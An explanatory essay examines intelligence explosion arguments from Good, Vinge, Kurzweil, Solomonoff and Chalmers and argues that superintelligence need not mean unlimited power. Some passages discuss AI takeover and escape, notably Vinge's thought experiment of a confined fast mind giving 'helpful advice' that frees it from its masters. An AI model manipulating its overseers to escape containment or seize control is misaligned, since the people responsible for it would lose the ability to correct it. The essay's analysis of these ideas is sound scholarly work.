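# What intelligence explosion arguments claim, and whether superintelligence implies unlimited power

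## What superintelligence and unlimited power mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still, until machine ability far exceeds human ability. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. The feedback loop at its centre is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes to the research that produces more capable AI, with or without human help. Many writers use the term "technological singularity" for the upheaval that would follow. In mathematics, a singularity in a model is a point in time at which a quantity goes to infinity, but people now use the popular term loosely, even for growth that contains no such point.

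Popular accounts of an intelligence explosion often add that the resulting machine would know everything and could do anything. Evidence that it would be smarter than people does little to support this far stronger claim.

### Intelligence and superintelligence

In these arguments, intelligence means the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of tasks by learning, predicting and planning. This definition covers only results, so a system could be highly intelligent without having consciousness, wisdom or good intentions.

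Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned roughly this idea into a formula in 2007. Take every task that a computer program could describe, score the agent on each, and add up the scores, with simple tasks counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is a task together with its surroundings, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses this score for its own definitions. The scale is continuous, with no natural mark where superintelligence begins, but it has a maximum. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which no real computer could run, reaches that maximum by construction. Even maximum intelligence on this scale does not mean success at everything, because AIXI has only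 the best average reward, and a more specialised system can beat it on a particular set of tasks.

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the wording that Wikipedia reproduces, it is a mind that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". The breadth matters because machines have long beaten people at arithmetic and chess. The definition is still vague. Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Danger Ahead With AI*, a lecture critical of Bostrom, points out that Bostrom concedes this about a similar preliminary version, which uses "the best current human minds" as the point of comparison.

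Genewein and colleagues use a much stricter definition in their report, first posted in June 2026 and since revised. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it should finish perhaps ten times sooner. That comes to hundreds of thousands of expert-years of work in a year or less. The experts get only the technology and textbooks of 2010. The definition would not work without this limit, because the experts could spend their decade building a superintelligence and have it do the task.

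DeepMind's definition is much harder to meet than Bostrom's. A system that far surpassed every living chemist at chemistry, every lawyer at law, and so on through the professions would meet Bostrom's. But it might still achieve less in ten years than a big pharmaceutical company does, and then it would not meet DeepMind's.

Systems could also meet either standard in different ways. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, lists his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks so fast that the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that can be split into parallel parts. A million copies of a competent engineer would be one, even if no single copy had an idea that a good human engineer would miss. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans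 in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

All these definitions compare a machine with people, so they set no absolute level of ability. In *Superintelligent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the dangers of AI for decades, defines a superintelligence as a system that, in every cognitive domain, is either better than all humans by a significant margin or at least optimal. The second option covers cases like tic-tac-toe, where two careful players always draw, so even a superintelligence cannot beat a careful human.

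Headroom is the gap between human performance and the best possible performance. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, describes two ways for it to be small. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. The paper's main example of the second kind is long-range prediction of chaotic systems. Heninger and Johnson define "superintelligence" more generously than any other source here, as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that is limited only by the laws of physics. They chose this definition because any limit on such a system also applies to anything less capable.

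If strategy, persuasion and weapons design count among the "domains of interest", then a superintelligence is by definition better than people at gaining power. The definition leaves open how much power this skill would bring it from a given starting position.

### All-knowing, all-powerful, or merely dominant

Omniscience means knowing every truth, including truths about the future. The best-known secular picture of it comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the situation of every object at one instant, and was vast enough to analyse all this information. Nothing would be uncertain to such an intellect, and it would know the future as well as the past. Heninger and Johnson quote the passage as one reason why people expect so much from superintelligence. An intelligence explosion would supply the analysis, but the laws and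 the data would have to come from somewhere else.

Omnipotence is harder to define. The paradox of the stone shows why a first definition, "able to do anything", fails. Can an omnipotent being make a stone so heavy that it cannot lift it? If so, it cannot lift the stone, and if not, it cannot make the stone, so either way there is something it cannot do.

The usual reply to the stone paradox narrows the definition of omnipotence. Thomas Aquinas held that omnipotence covers everything that involves no contradiction, and in 1963 the philosopher George Mavrodes applied this to the stone. He argued that "a stone too heavy for an omnipotent being to lift" describes nothing, just like "a square circle", so failing to make one is not a lack of power. Some philosophers reject such a restriction, including Descartes, who held that God controls even the truths of arithmetic.

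On the narrower definition, an omnipotent being can bring about anything possible, but "possible" can mean three things. If it means free of contradiction, the being could send a signal faster than light, since that involves no contradiction. If it means permitted by physics, the being couldn't send that signal but could still do a great deal that nobody knows how to do. If it means possible for this agent, with the energy, tools and time it actually has, then everyone is omnipotent, because everyone can do whatever they can do. A prediction that a superintelligence could do "anything possible" is uninformative until the person making it says which meaning they intend.

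Everyday usage is looser still. *Embodying the avatar of an omnipotent agent*, a psychology study that gave volunteers the virtual body of God, uses "absolute power that does not meet obstacles" as a working definition of omnipotence, but says there is no unique way to conceptualise it.

Debates about AI risk mostly concern a lesser kind of power than omnipotence, which Bostrom named decisive strategic advantage: a lead large enough to let a machine, company or state dominate the world. This power depends on how strong the holder's rivals are and can grow because they get weaker, whereas omnipotence doesn't depend on rivals. A chess program can beat every human alive even though the rules limit what it can do. For example, it can't checkmate a bare king with only a king and a knight, because no such checkmate exists. Likewise, a proof that no machine could be omnipotent would not settle whether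 a machine could take over.

### Six claims that people run together

Much of the confusion comes from treating a string of separate claims as one. They form a rough ladder, from modest to extravagant.

| Claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Machines can surpass us | No barrier sits near the human level, across a broad range of tasks |
| They can improve their successors | Their skill extends to AI research, and they have the chips, power and experiments that research uses up |
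| The gains accelerate | Each improvement speeds up later ones by more than rising difficulty slows them down |
| The result is far above us | Progress lasts long enough, and the limits lie far off |
| It can overpower us | Better thinking turns into control over people, money and machines, against resistance |
| It can do anything | Nothing in physics, logic, time or missing information stands in the way |

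Of the six, the claim that machines can surpass people has the best support. Machines already do so in many single domains, and Genewein and colleagues list advantages that grow with computing power, including processing speed, larger working memory and exact copying of a trained system with everything it has learned. They consider a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems. Heninger and Johnson argue more simply that it would be a suspicious coincidence if humans were close to the maximum possible intelligence.

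Good got from there to self-improvement in one step, by observing that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. But a machine can contribute to its successor without producing large gains. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), applies the term recursive self-improvement to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. He includes cases where the process only multiplies the speed of progress and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. One possible cause of fizzling out is a bottleneck, a step that limits the pace of the whole process because nobody can speed it up along with the rest. If each new model needs a three-month training run, brilliant ideas between runs do not make the runs shorter.

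A common model gives the rate of AI progress as dA/dt = kA^r, where A is present ability, k is a constant and r is the growth exponent, which measures how strongly present ability speeds further gains. If r is one half, ability grows with the square of time. The machines are helping to improve themselves, and each year's gain is bigger than the last, but the percentage growth rate falls every year. Steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1. If r is above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen; they expect the model to stop fitting first.

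Even a real acceleration may not end far above human intelligence. It could level off early, or it could increase something other than intelligence. Ord notes that much recent work models gains in computational efficiency, which let the same chips run more AI workers. He calls this an efficiency explosion. It would give the world an enormous amount of cheap research labour, which may or may not add up to the deeper kind of ability Good had in mind.

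Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, recursive improvement, and large collectives of AI systems working together. Even if a sceptic shows that self-improvement will not run away, superintelligence could still come slowly.

The two strongest claims are that a superintelligence could overpower humanity and that it could do anything. Unlike the others, they concern the world outside the computer. Heninger and Johnson write that even unbounded cognitive ability "does not imply unbounded skill when interacting with the world". To overpower humanity, an AI would have to turn thought into action against opponents who already hold most of the resources, and growth curves don't measure how well it could do that. It might not need to be far more intelligent than us, though, if enough human-level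 copies could act together. Being able to do anything would take much more. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, reject that claim outright under the heading "ASI is neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

### "God-like AI"

Although serious researchers plainly reject omnipotence, language that suggests it is easy to find. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI startups and co-author of the annual State of AI Report, published an essay in the *Financial Times* under a headline about the race to "God-like AI". Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) quotes his warning that it could be "a force beyond our control or understanding". The *FT* essay also discusses the "evangelists of God-like AI", who hope that it will solve humanity's biggest challenges. Taken literally, Hogarth's warning is about an AI that people could not control. Such an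 AI could still be far from all-powerful, so "God-like" suggests more than his argument requires.

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people make the same association. Spatola and Urbanska (2020), in *God-like robots*, asked 76 psychology students in France how they felt about gods, AI, robots, humans and animals. The students felt similarly about AI and robots, and their feelings about both were closer to their feelings about gods than to those about humans or animals. The link was strong for anger and disappointment (a coefficient of 0.61) and weak for positive feelings such as trust (0.17). In a second experiment, 49 people saw a brief prompt and then had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word. After a prompt about gods, they recognised religious words 59 milliseconds faster than neutral ones, and the difference was the same after a prompt about AI or robots. After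 a prompt about humans or animals, it was 8 milliseconds, which was indistinguishable from chance.

The result is neat but narrow. The samples are small, and the first experiment's questionnaire was adapted from a scale for attitudes toward God, which is an odd choice for studying robots. Spatola and Urbanska themselves offer a more mundane explanation, that people may simply group together everything that is "not like me".

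A larger experiment measured something a little closer to beliefs about power. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 participants read about recent advances either in AI or in other sciences. Participants found both sets about equally impressive, but they associated the AI advances much less with "laws of nature". The researchers took this as a sign that people see AI as less constrained by those laws, though they acknowledge that association and constraint are different things. They also report that 76 business executives left a day-long AI seminar believing that automation lets humans "break" laws of nature, but this is a belief about what humans can do with machines, not about what machines can do on their own.

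People may attribute omniscience to AI more readily than omnipotence. A blog article from Heidelberg University's *AI and Religion* argues that quick, fluent answers from chatbots, available on every phone, create an impression of omniscience and even omnipresence. This is plausible, but it is an observation rather than a measurement. *ASI as the New God* (2024), the most openly theological treatment, lists divine attributes beside those of a future superintelligence in a table, but concedes in the entry on computational supremacy that the machine would be "not omnipotent".

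Together, the studies show that people connect AI with gods. None tested whether people think a superintelligence would have unlimited power, so there is weaker evidence that this belief is common.

Some of that evidence comes from researchers describing their own field. Heninger and Johnson open by remarking that people often implicitly assume that a superintelligence's power will be "practically unbounded". The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describing a common assumption that self-improvement would produce a "godlike intellectual power that would be able to solve any problem". Both sources set out the assumption in order to attack it. Heninger and Johnson name nobody who holds it. Heylighen cites several writers on the intelligence explosion in that passage, including the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, but quotes none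 of them making such a claim.

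## What the early singularity writers claimed

Heylighen had some grounds for naming Vinge. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) does mention "benevolent gods", though in a passage about a future that Vinge expected competition to rule out. Other early texts can also mix careful inferences with wild phrases and predicted dates. The dates depend on neither, so whether they prove right doesn't settle whether the inferences are sound or the phrases accurate.

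### Von Neumann, Turing and Good

The word "singularity" came into the subject through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam mentions a conversation about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He gives the subject one sentence, doesn't mention thinking machines or give a date, and doesn't make clear who chose the word. Vinge, who quotes the line, admits that von Neumann seems to have had normal technical progress in mind.

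In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes as close as you like to every possible value, so it has no limit, finite or infinite. The function 1/z, by contrast, goes to infinity as z approaches zero. One sentence isn't enough to tell whether the phrase was meant strictly, but if it was, it describes a breakdown of forecasting better than it describes infinite growth. Von Neumann's own forecasting was uneven. Ulam found most of his guesses about the Second World War "amazingly correct", but after the war von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, and it didn't happen.

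*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing in 1951. Turing thought that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research lecture, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once people had a machine good enough to design a better one. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. The outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good assumed that the machines would have enough power to exterminate us and didn't explain how they would get it.

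Good published the famous version six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument uses no computing trends or measurements. A Gizmodo article calls it "a simple and elegant proof".

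Only the first half is close to a proof. By definition, the machine is a better designer than any human. Since humans designed it, we can reasonably expect it to design something better still, although Good compares it with one clever person, while whole industries build computers. An explosion also requires the process to repeat, with each machine building the next, which Ord points out Good leaves implicit. Even repetition isn't enough. Good's definition allows a series in which the second machine gains one unit of ability over the first, the third gains half a unit over the second, the fourth gains a quarter over the third, and so on. Every machine in this series builds a better one, forever, but the total gain never reaches two units.

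"Unquestionably" is therefore too strong, and it is an odd word for Good to use because he was a Bayesian, someone who treats beliefs as probabilities to revise as evidence comes in. According to the same Gizmodo article, he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from any evidence that turned up.

Good is more careful elsewhere. He writes that it is "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He calls the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him often leave out that condition. One online collection of Good's sayings puts a full stop before it, and Ord's quotation ends a sentence earlier.

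Good saw danger in not building the machine as well as in building it, since his paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". One section, about four pages long, covers such machines and their value, and most of the rest concerns how a brain or a machine might represent meaning and recall it. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he asked of later ones, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His abstract calls the machine a "deus ex machina", the god whom ancient playwrights lowered onto the stage to resolve the plot, though this is more a joke about its origin than a claim about its powers. He claims that it would master intellectual activities, above all invention. A Roanoke College page quotes him as also expecting "useful political and economic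 suggestions", which someone would still have to carry out.

### Solomonoff's milestones and Moravec's hardware

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, tried to turn Good's picture into a schedule. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, sets out six future milestones:

- a general theory of problem solving
- a machine that can usefully work on improving itself
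- a machine that can read almost any English text and absorb it
- a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science
- a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community
- a machine with many times that capacity

He considered the general theory the critical bottleneck and estimated that it would take 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 "much more likely". The next two steps might then take as little as five or ten years, and the human-level machine a few more. The 2-to-25-year range puts that machine between the mid-1990s and the early 2020s, though with the full 50 years it could arrive as late as the 2040s.

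Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing would keep halving every four years or so, and that the halving time would itself halve once artificial researchers matched human ones in number. The equations he built on this reach infinity at a finite date, around 2036 with his preferred numbers. He did not believe that result. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and that "infinity is a bit high". He considered a hundredfold growth of the scientific community a reasonable expectation for the last eleven years of the schedule. He also wrote that a few new technologies in sight could keep costs falling for a while, but that beyond those we have only a faith based on past performance.

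To convey what a hundredfold community would mean, he listed a century of discoveries and inventions, including relativity, aeroplanes, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers, and asked readers to imagine receiving them all in a single year. But he thought people would still have to decide what to do with the inventions, and he pointed out that they had managed nuclear energy poorly even with decades to think about it. In this paper, one of the earliest mathematical treatments of the intelligence explosion, he also explicitly denied that his machines would be omniscient and listed limits on what they could forecast. For example, if a forecast changes people's behaviour once they hear it, there may be no correct forecast that anyone could publish.

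The roboticist Hans Moravec addressed the narrower question of when computers would match the raw processing power of a human brain. Vinge reports that Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* put this ten to forty years away. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants agreed with Moravec. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave those computers short by a factor of ten billion. Matching the brain's processing power would guarantee very little by itself, because someone would still have to write the software. Vinge expected that to be a tricky process with many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after the hardware had well surpassed the brain.

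### Vinge's wall

Vinge's paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center did more than any other to link the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. He had already been writing about the idea for a decade. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a 1983 piece for *Omni* magazine as his first attempt in print.

Vinge describes four ways superhuman intelligence might appear: in computers, in large networks together with their users, in people closely linked to machines, and in biologically improved humans. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and he bases his date mainly on that trend. He is aware that enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years, so he gives a specific range, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

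Vinge's argument is separate from his predicted date, and he describes it as an analogy. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection works, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. Humans can simulate the possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argues that minds able to run such simulations much faster than ours would open a gap as wide as the one between us and other animals, and he sees no reason why they wouldn't create even more intelligent minds in even less time. The analogy works best for problems that a mind can simulate well.

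Vinge makes a much bolder claim about control. From the human point of view, he writes, the change would throw away all the previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", in a runaway "beyond any hope of control". But a process that people can't control need not be all-powerful. People can fail to control an epidemic, for instance. He also softens the claim later in the paper, writing that even the largest avalanche starts with small things and that we have the freedom to set the initial conditions.

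Vernor Vinge argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will, and nobody can prevent it. In his view, every advance in automation brings such large military, economic and even artistic advantages that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. This is a claim about rivalry between people, and it could be right even if the machines turned out to be only modestly capable.

Vinge argues against locking the machine up with a thought experiment in which you are confined to your house, with limited data access to the outside, and your masters think a million times more slowly than you do. Ten years of your planning would take about five minutes of their time. Vinge has little doubt that within a few years of your own time you would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He calls a mind of this kind, human in design but running very fast, "weak superhumanity",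 one of two kinds of superhuman mind he distinguishes. He adds that it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks would give it more than 50,000 years of its own time.

Vinge uses "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs from ours in kind as well as speed. He asks us to imagine speeding up a dog's mind enormously. The dog could live through a thousand years and probably still not reach a single human insight, unless someone also rewired it. Bostrom later drew much the same distinction between speed and quality superintelligence. Vinge thought most speculation was about the weak kind, which is only faster, and that the strong kind was the better guide to the future. When he tries to describe strong superhumanity, he mentions communication far faster than speech, and selves that can copy parts of themselves, merge, and grow or shrink to suit a problem.

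A weakly superhuman mind thinks like a human but faster, so a human could in principle work out anything it did, given centuries. A strongly superhuman mind might have ideas that no human could reach in any amount of time. Neither kind would necessarily be able to make the world do what it wanted, since the prisoner in the house, for example, still needs the masters to take the advice.

Vinge uses his best-known image, the "opaque wall across the future", to describe a problem facing science fiction writers. They could once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, he writes, but now their most diligent extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. The wall is a limit on what writers can foresee. It would be just as opaque if the beings behind it were strange but weak, so it implies nothing about how much they can do. Vinge likewise defines the Singularity by the limits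 of our models, as a point "where our models must be discarded". He doesn't hold to this strictly, since he goes on to describe how the new minds would communicate.

One reply to him, in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, is that understanding can be partial. Creatures far simpler than us cope with the few parts of human behaviour that matter to them, often at our expense, without understanding the rest. Similarly, we might predict some simple things about posthuman behaviour while understanding almost nothing about posthuman thought.

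Vinge discusses building rules into a machine, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He imagines a willing slave with a thousand times a person's capabilities in every way, which could satisfy that person's every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. A world full of these would be "a new universe we never really understood", inhabited by "benevolent gods". He finds the dream lovely, but argues that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals. Even in the dream, a thousand times human capability is finite, and the wishes have to be safe.

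Vinge returns to God at the end, quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is "what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". This defines God by what we fail to understand, so a being could meet the definition and still be unable to do many things.

### Kurzweil's law

The inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his argument on the trend of accelerating progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) holds that every evolutionary process, including technology, uses the products of one stage to build the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. He adds that success attracts more resources, which makes the growth rate itself increase. Each method eventually runs out of potential, and a new one takes over.

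His evidence is a chart of how much computing speed a thousand dollars bought, based on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He estimated that this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's Law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, was the fifth technology to continue the trend. He expected it to end by 2019 and another technology to replace it.

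Much of the argument depends on the replacement step. Five technologies in succession are decent evidence for a sixth, but the law gives no reason to think the supply will never run out, and Solomonoff had called the same expectation a faith. The replacement step also makes the law hard to test, since a defender can treat any slowdown as a pause before the next technology.

Kurzweil's most quoted numbers are less empirical than they look. He writes that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate". He gets this figure by assuming that the rate doubles every decade and counting each whole decade at the rate reached by its end. Smooth doubling gives a little under 15,000. The difference hardly matters, but neither figure is an observation, because no instrument measures a year of progress. In a thought experiment in the same essay, he argues that scientists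 who think a million times faster would make a century of progress in an hour. The arithmetic is right for thinking time, since a million hours is about 114 years, but it applies to progress only if progress consists entirely of thinking.

His boldest claim is that by the end of the century nonbiological intelligence will be "trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence". Eighty doublings multiply a quantity by about a trillion trillion, and he expected computing power to double every year, so this looks like a projection of computing hardware. If so, the figure measures calculations, and a system that does a thousand times as many calculations is not necessarily a thousand times as capable. He adds that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that people will lose the illusion that they can pull the plug. Yet a few paragraphs later he expects the new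 intelligences to seem like "transcendent servants" to biological humans, whose wishes will take up a trivial part of their attention.

Kurzweil denies that progress will become infinite. He writes that it will "appear to explode into infinity", but only from the limited perspective of people today. Mathematically there is no rupture, and "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". He is right about the curves he uses, because an exponential is finite at every date, and so is his "double" exponential, whose growth rate also grows. An exponential has no special steep part, since the point where it seems to go vertical depends on the scale of the graph. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, takes "singularity" in its mathematical sense, with the rate of progress as the quantity that goes to infinity. That reading fits the word, but Kurzweil rejects it in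 his essay.

### How the dates have fared

| Who | What | When | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Missed |
| Solomonoff | Human-level problem solving in several fields | Mid-1990s to early 2020s on his likelier figures | Disputable; his widest range is still open |
| Moravec, as Vinge reports him | Computers match the brain's processing power | About 2002 to 2032, counting from the workshop | Depends on the estimate of the brain |
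| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | Computers "disappear" and eyeglasses write displays onto the retina | 2009 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | An AI can do everything any human can | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | Merging with machines multiplies our intelligence a billionfold | 2045 | Open |

Good was too early in predicting when someone would build the first machine. His error is the clearest, but it does the least damage to his argument, because the deduction doesn't depend on when that happens.

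Whether Moravec was right depends on how much computing a brain does. The fastest supercomputers are now tens of millions of times faster than those of 1992. If the gap between the 1992 machines and the brain was a factor of a thousand, as the optimists at the workshop thought, computers closed it long ago, but if it was ten billion, the largest machines are still short by a factor of several hundred. Kurzweil puts the brain at 20 million billion calculations per second in older essays that he reposted in *celebrating* (2020), a page for the fifteenth anniversary of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. The fastest supercomputers passed that figure in the 2010s.

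Solomonoff's predicted order of events has proved less accurate than his dates. He expected a general theory of problem solving to come first and everything else to depend on it. Today's language models read and use English text very well, which was his third milestone, but they learned to do so by training on huge amounts of data, without any agreed theory of the kind he wanted.

Vinge gave himself two deadlines. His abstract promises the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", which ran out in 2023, but the range in the main text has four years left. He also described what failure would look like: hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the growing complexity of chip design. That didn't happen. He kept the possibility of failure in mind all the same, and in 2007 gave a talk with the title *What If the Singularity Does NOT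 Happen?*

It is harder to say what would count as success, because Vinge never defines "greater than human intelligence" precisely. Machines in 2026 beat people at many intellectual tasks, but Vinge describes superhuman minds driving progress, including the creation of their own successors. In August 2026, Ord listed ways in which AI already helps to build AI, such as finding better training methods, writing code and running experiments. He calls these "minor examples" of partial automation and still treats an intelligence explosion as something that might happen. He also notes that leading companies increasingly talk about handing more of this work to AI.

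Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2009 deserve some weight because he was so confident. In a text on his website, he writes that his models had proved predictive in the 1990s, then moves straight on to retinal displays and computers that vanish from sight. The trend in computing power held up much better than his account of what people would do with it. His 2029 forecast is only partly about computing power, since an AI that can do "everything that any human being can do" needs more than that. His 2045 claim is about humans merging with machines, so even a very powerful AI would not fulfil it by itself.

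### Three schools

By 2007, people were conflating these ideas in public discussion, which annoyed Yudkowsky (2007). On the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, he sorted the ideas into three schools and gave each a core claim and a stronger one. He argued that the core claims support each other but the strong claims tend to conflict.

Kurzweil represents the Accelerating Change school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the near future. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which let us predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. Vinge represents the Event Horizon school. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future far weirder than most science fiction, and its strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. Good and Yudkowsky himself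 represent the third school, the Intelligence Explosion. Its core claim is that smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

The schools conflict when someone extends Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the year 2099. According to Yudkowsky, this contradicts both the Event Horizon, which holds that such predictions are impossible, and the Intelligence Explosion, in which progress would outpace the old curve. Kurzweil's trillions of trillions are such a prediction, and he rejects the Event Horizon, saying that we have enough power of abstraction to make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity. Vinge fits the Event Horizon school less neatly than Yudkowsky suggests. He bases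 the Singularity's date on a hardware trend and its speed on a feedback loop, but says that we can't predict what comes after it. These claims are consistent because he extends the trend only as far as the Singularity.

The schools leave different questions about power unanswered. Accelerating Change is about how fast technology improves, and it doesn't settle who would control the results. Kurzweil describes machines as out of our control in one paragraph and as serving us in another.

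The strong Event Horizon claim, that predictions about a superhuman mind are impossible, can't support a belief in unlimited power, because "it could do anything" is such a prediction. The weaker form allows some forecasts. In Yudkowsky's example, you would have to play chess as well as IBM's computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. But you can expect it to beat you without knowing its moves, and you can be certain that it won't move a bishop like a knight.

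Of the three, the Intelligence Explosion comes closest to a claim about power, and only its definition includes a limit. The process produces minds "orders of magnitude more powerful than human" before it "hits physical limits". "Powerful" here describes mental ability, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain in this post how such a mind would come to control anything outside the computer. He says nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, would speed up progress further, but he doesn't say who would build it or how long that would take.

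## How an intelligence explosion is modelled

Good's argument takes three sentences and skips several steps. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing steps in *The Singularity* (2010), making it much easier to see what a critic would have to deny. Economists and computer scientists have modelled the same feedback loop with equations, and in some of these a quantity goes to infinity at a finite date. A reader could easily mistake this for a claim of unlimited power, so it matters which quantity becomes infinite.

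### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He uses "AI++" for superintelligence and sets the bar very high: it must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long, by which he means within centuries.
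2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, again within decades.

It follows that superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries. Every premise carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers keeps this definition narrow because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence.

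For the first premise, he argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He also argues that the brain is a machine that we will eventually be able to emulate.

The second premise depends on whether people can easily improve the method that produces AI. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Making a brain emulation more accurate has the same problem, because even a perfect copy is only as clever as the original. Machine learning can be improved, because engineers can refine the algorithm or extend the training. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, which supports this part of the argument. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

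The third premise restates Good's argument as a chain. Chalmers assumes that a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than any that designer could have built. The successor has the same advantage over its own designer, and so on. At 10% per generation, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations.

The argument assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. The thesis would fail if intelligence had a ceiling not far above the human level, if more intelligent systems were not better designers, or if returns diminished. In his example of diminishing returns, successive gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on never compound to more than about 21%.

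Chalmers still finds the thesis plausible, because fairly small differences between people seem to make large differences to what they design. His example is that Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing important. But Turing and the average person faced the same problems at the same time, whereas each generation of machines inherits the problems that its predecessors couldn't solve. The example is therefore good evidence that talent matters, but weak evidence that the next improvement will be as easy to find as the last. However, Chalmers only needs the thesis to hold for a hundred or so steps within one family of designs.

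Chalmers also shows how to make the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. It needs only some ability that amplifies itself. Programming might be one, if better programmers can create systems that program better still. Other abilities increase with it only if they correlate with it. He lists abilities that people care about, including doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world and being happy, and treats each correlation as a separate question.

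Chalmers thinks motivation is the obstacle most likely to stop the process. People might prevent the research, or AI+ systems might decide that creating successors isn't in their interest. The consensus among cadets and staff he spoke to at West Point, the US military academy, was that their government would not try to prevent the research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to succeed first.

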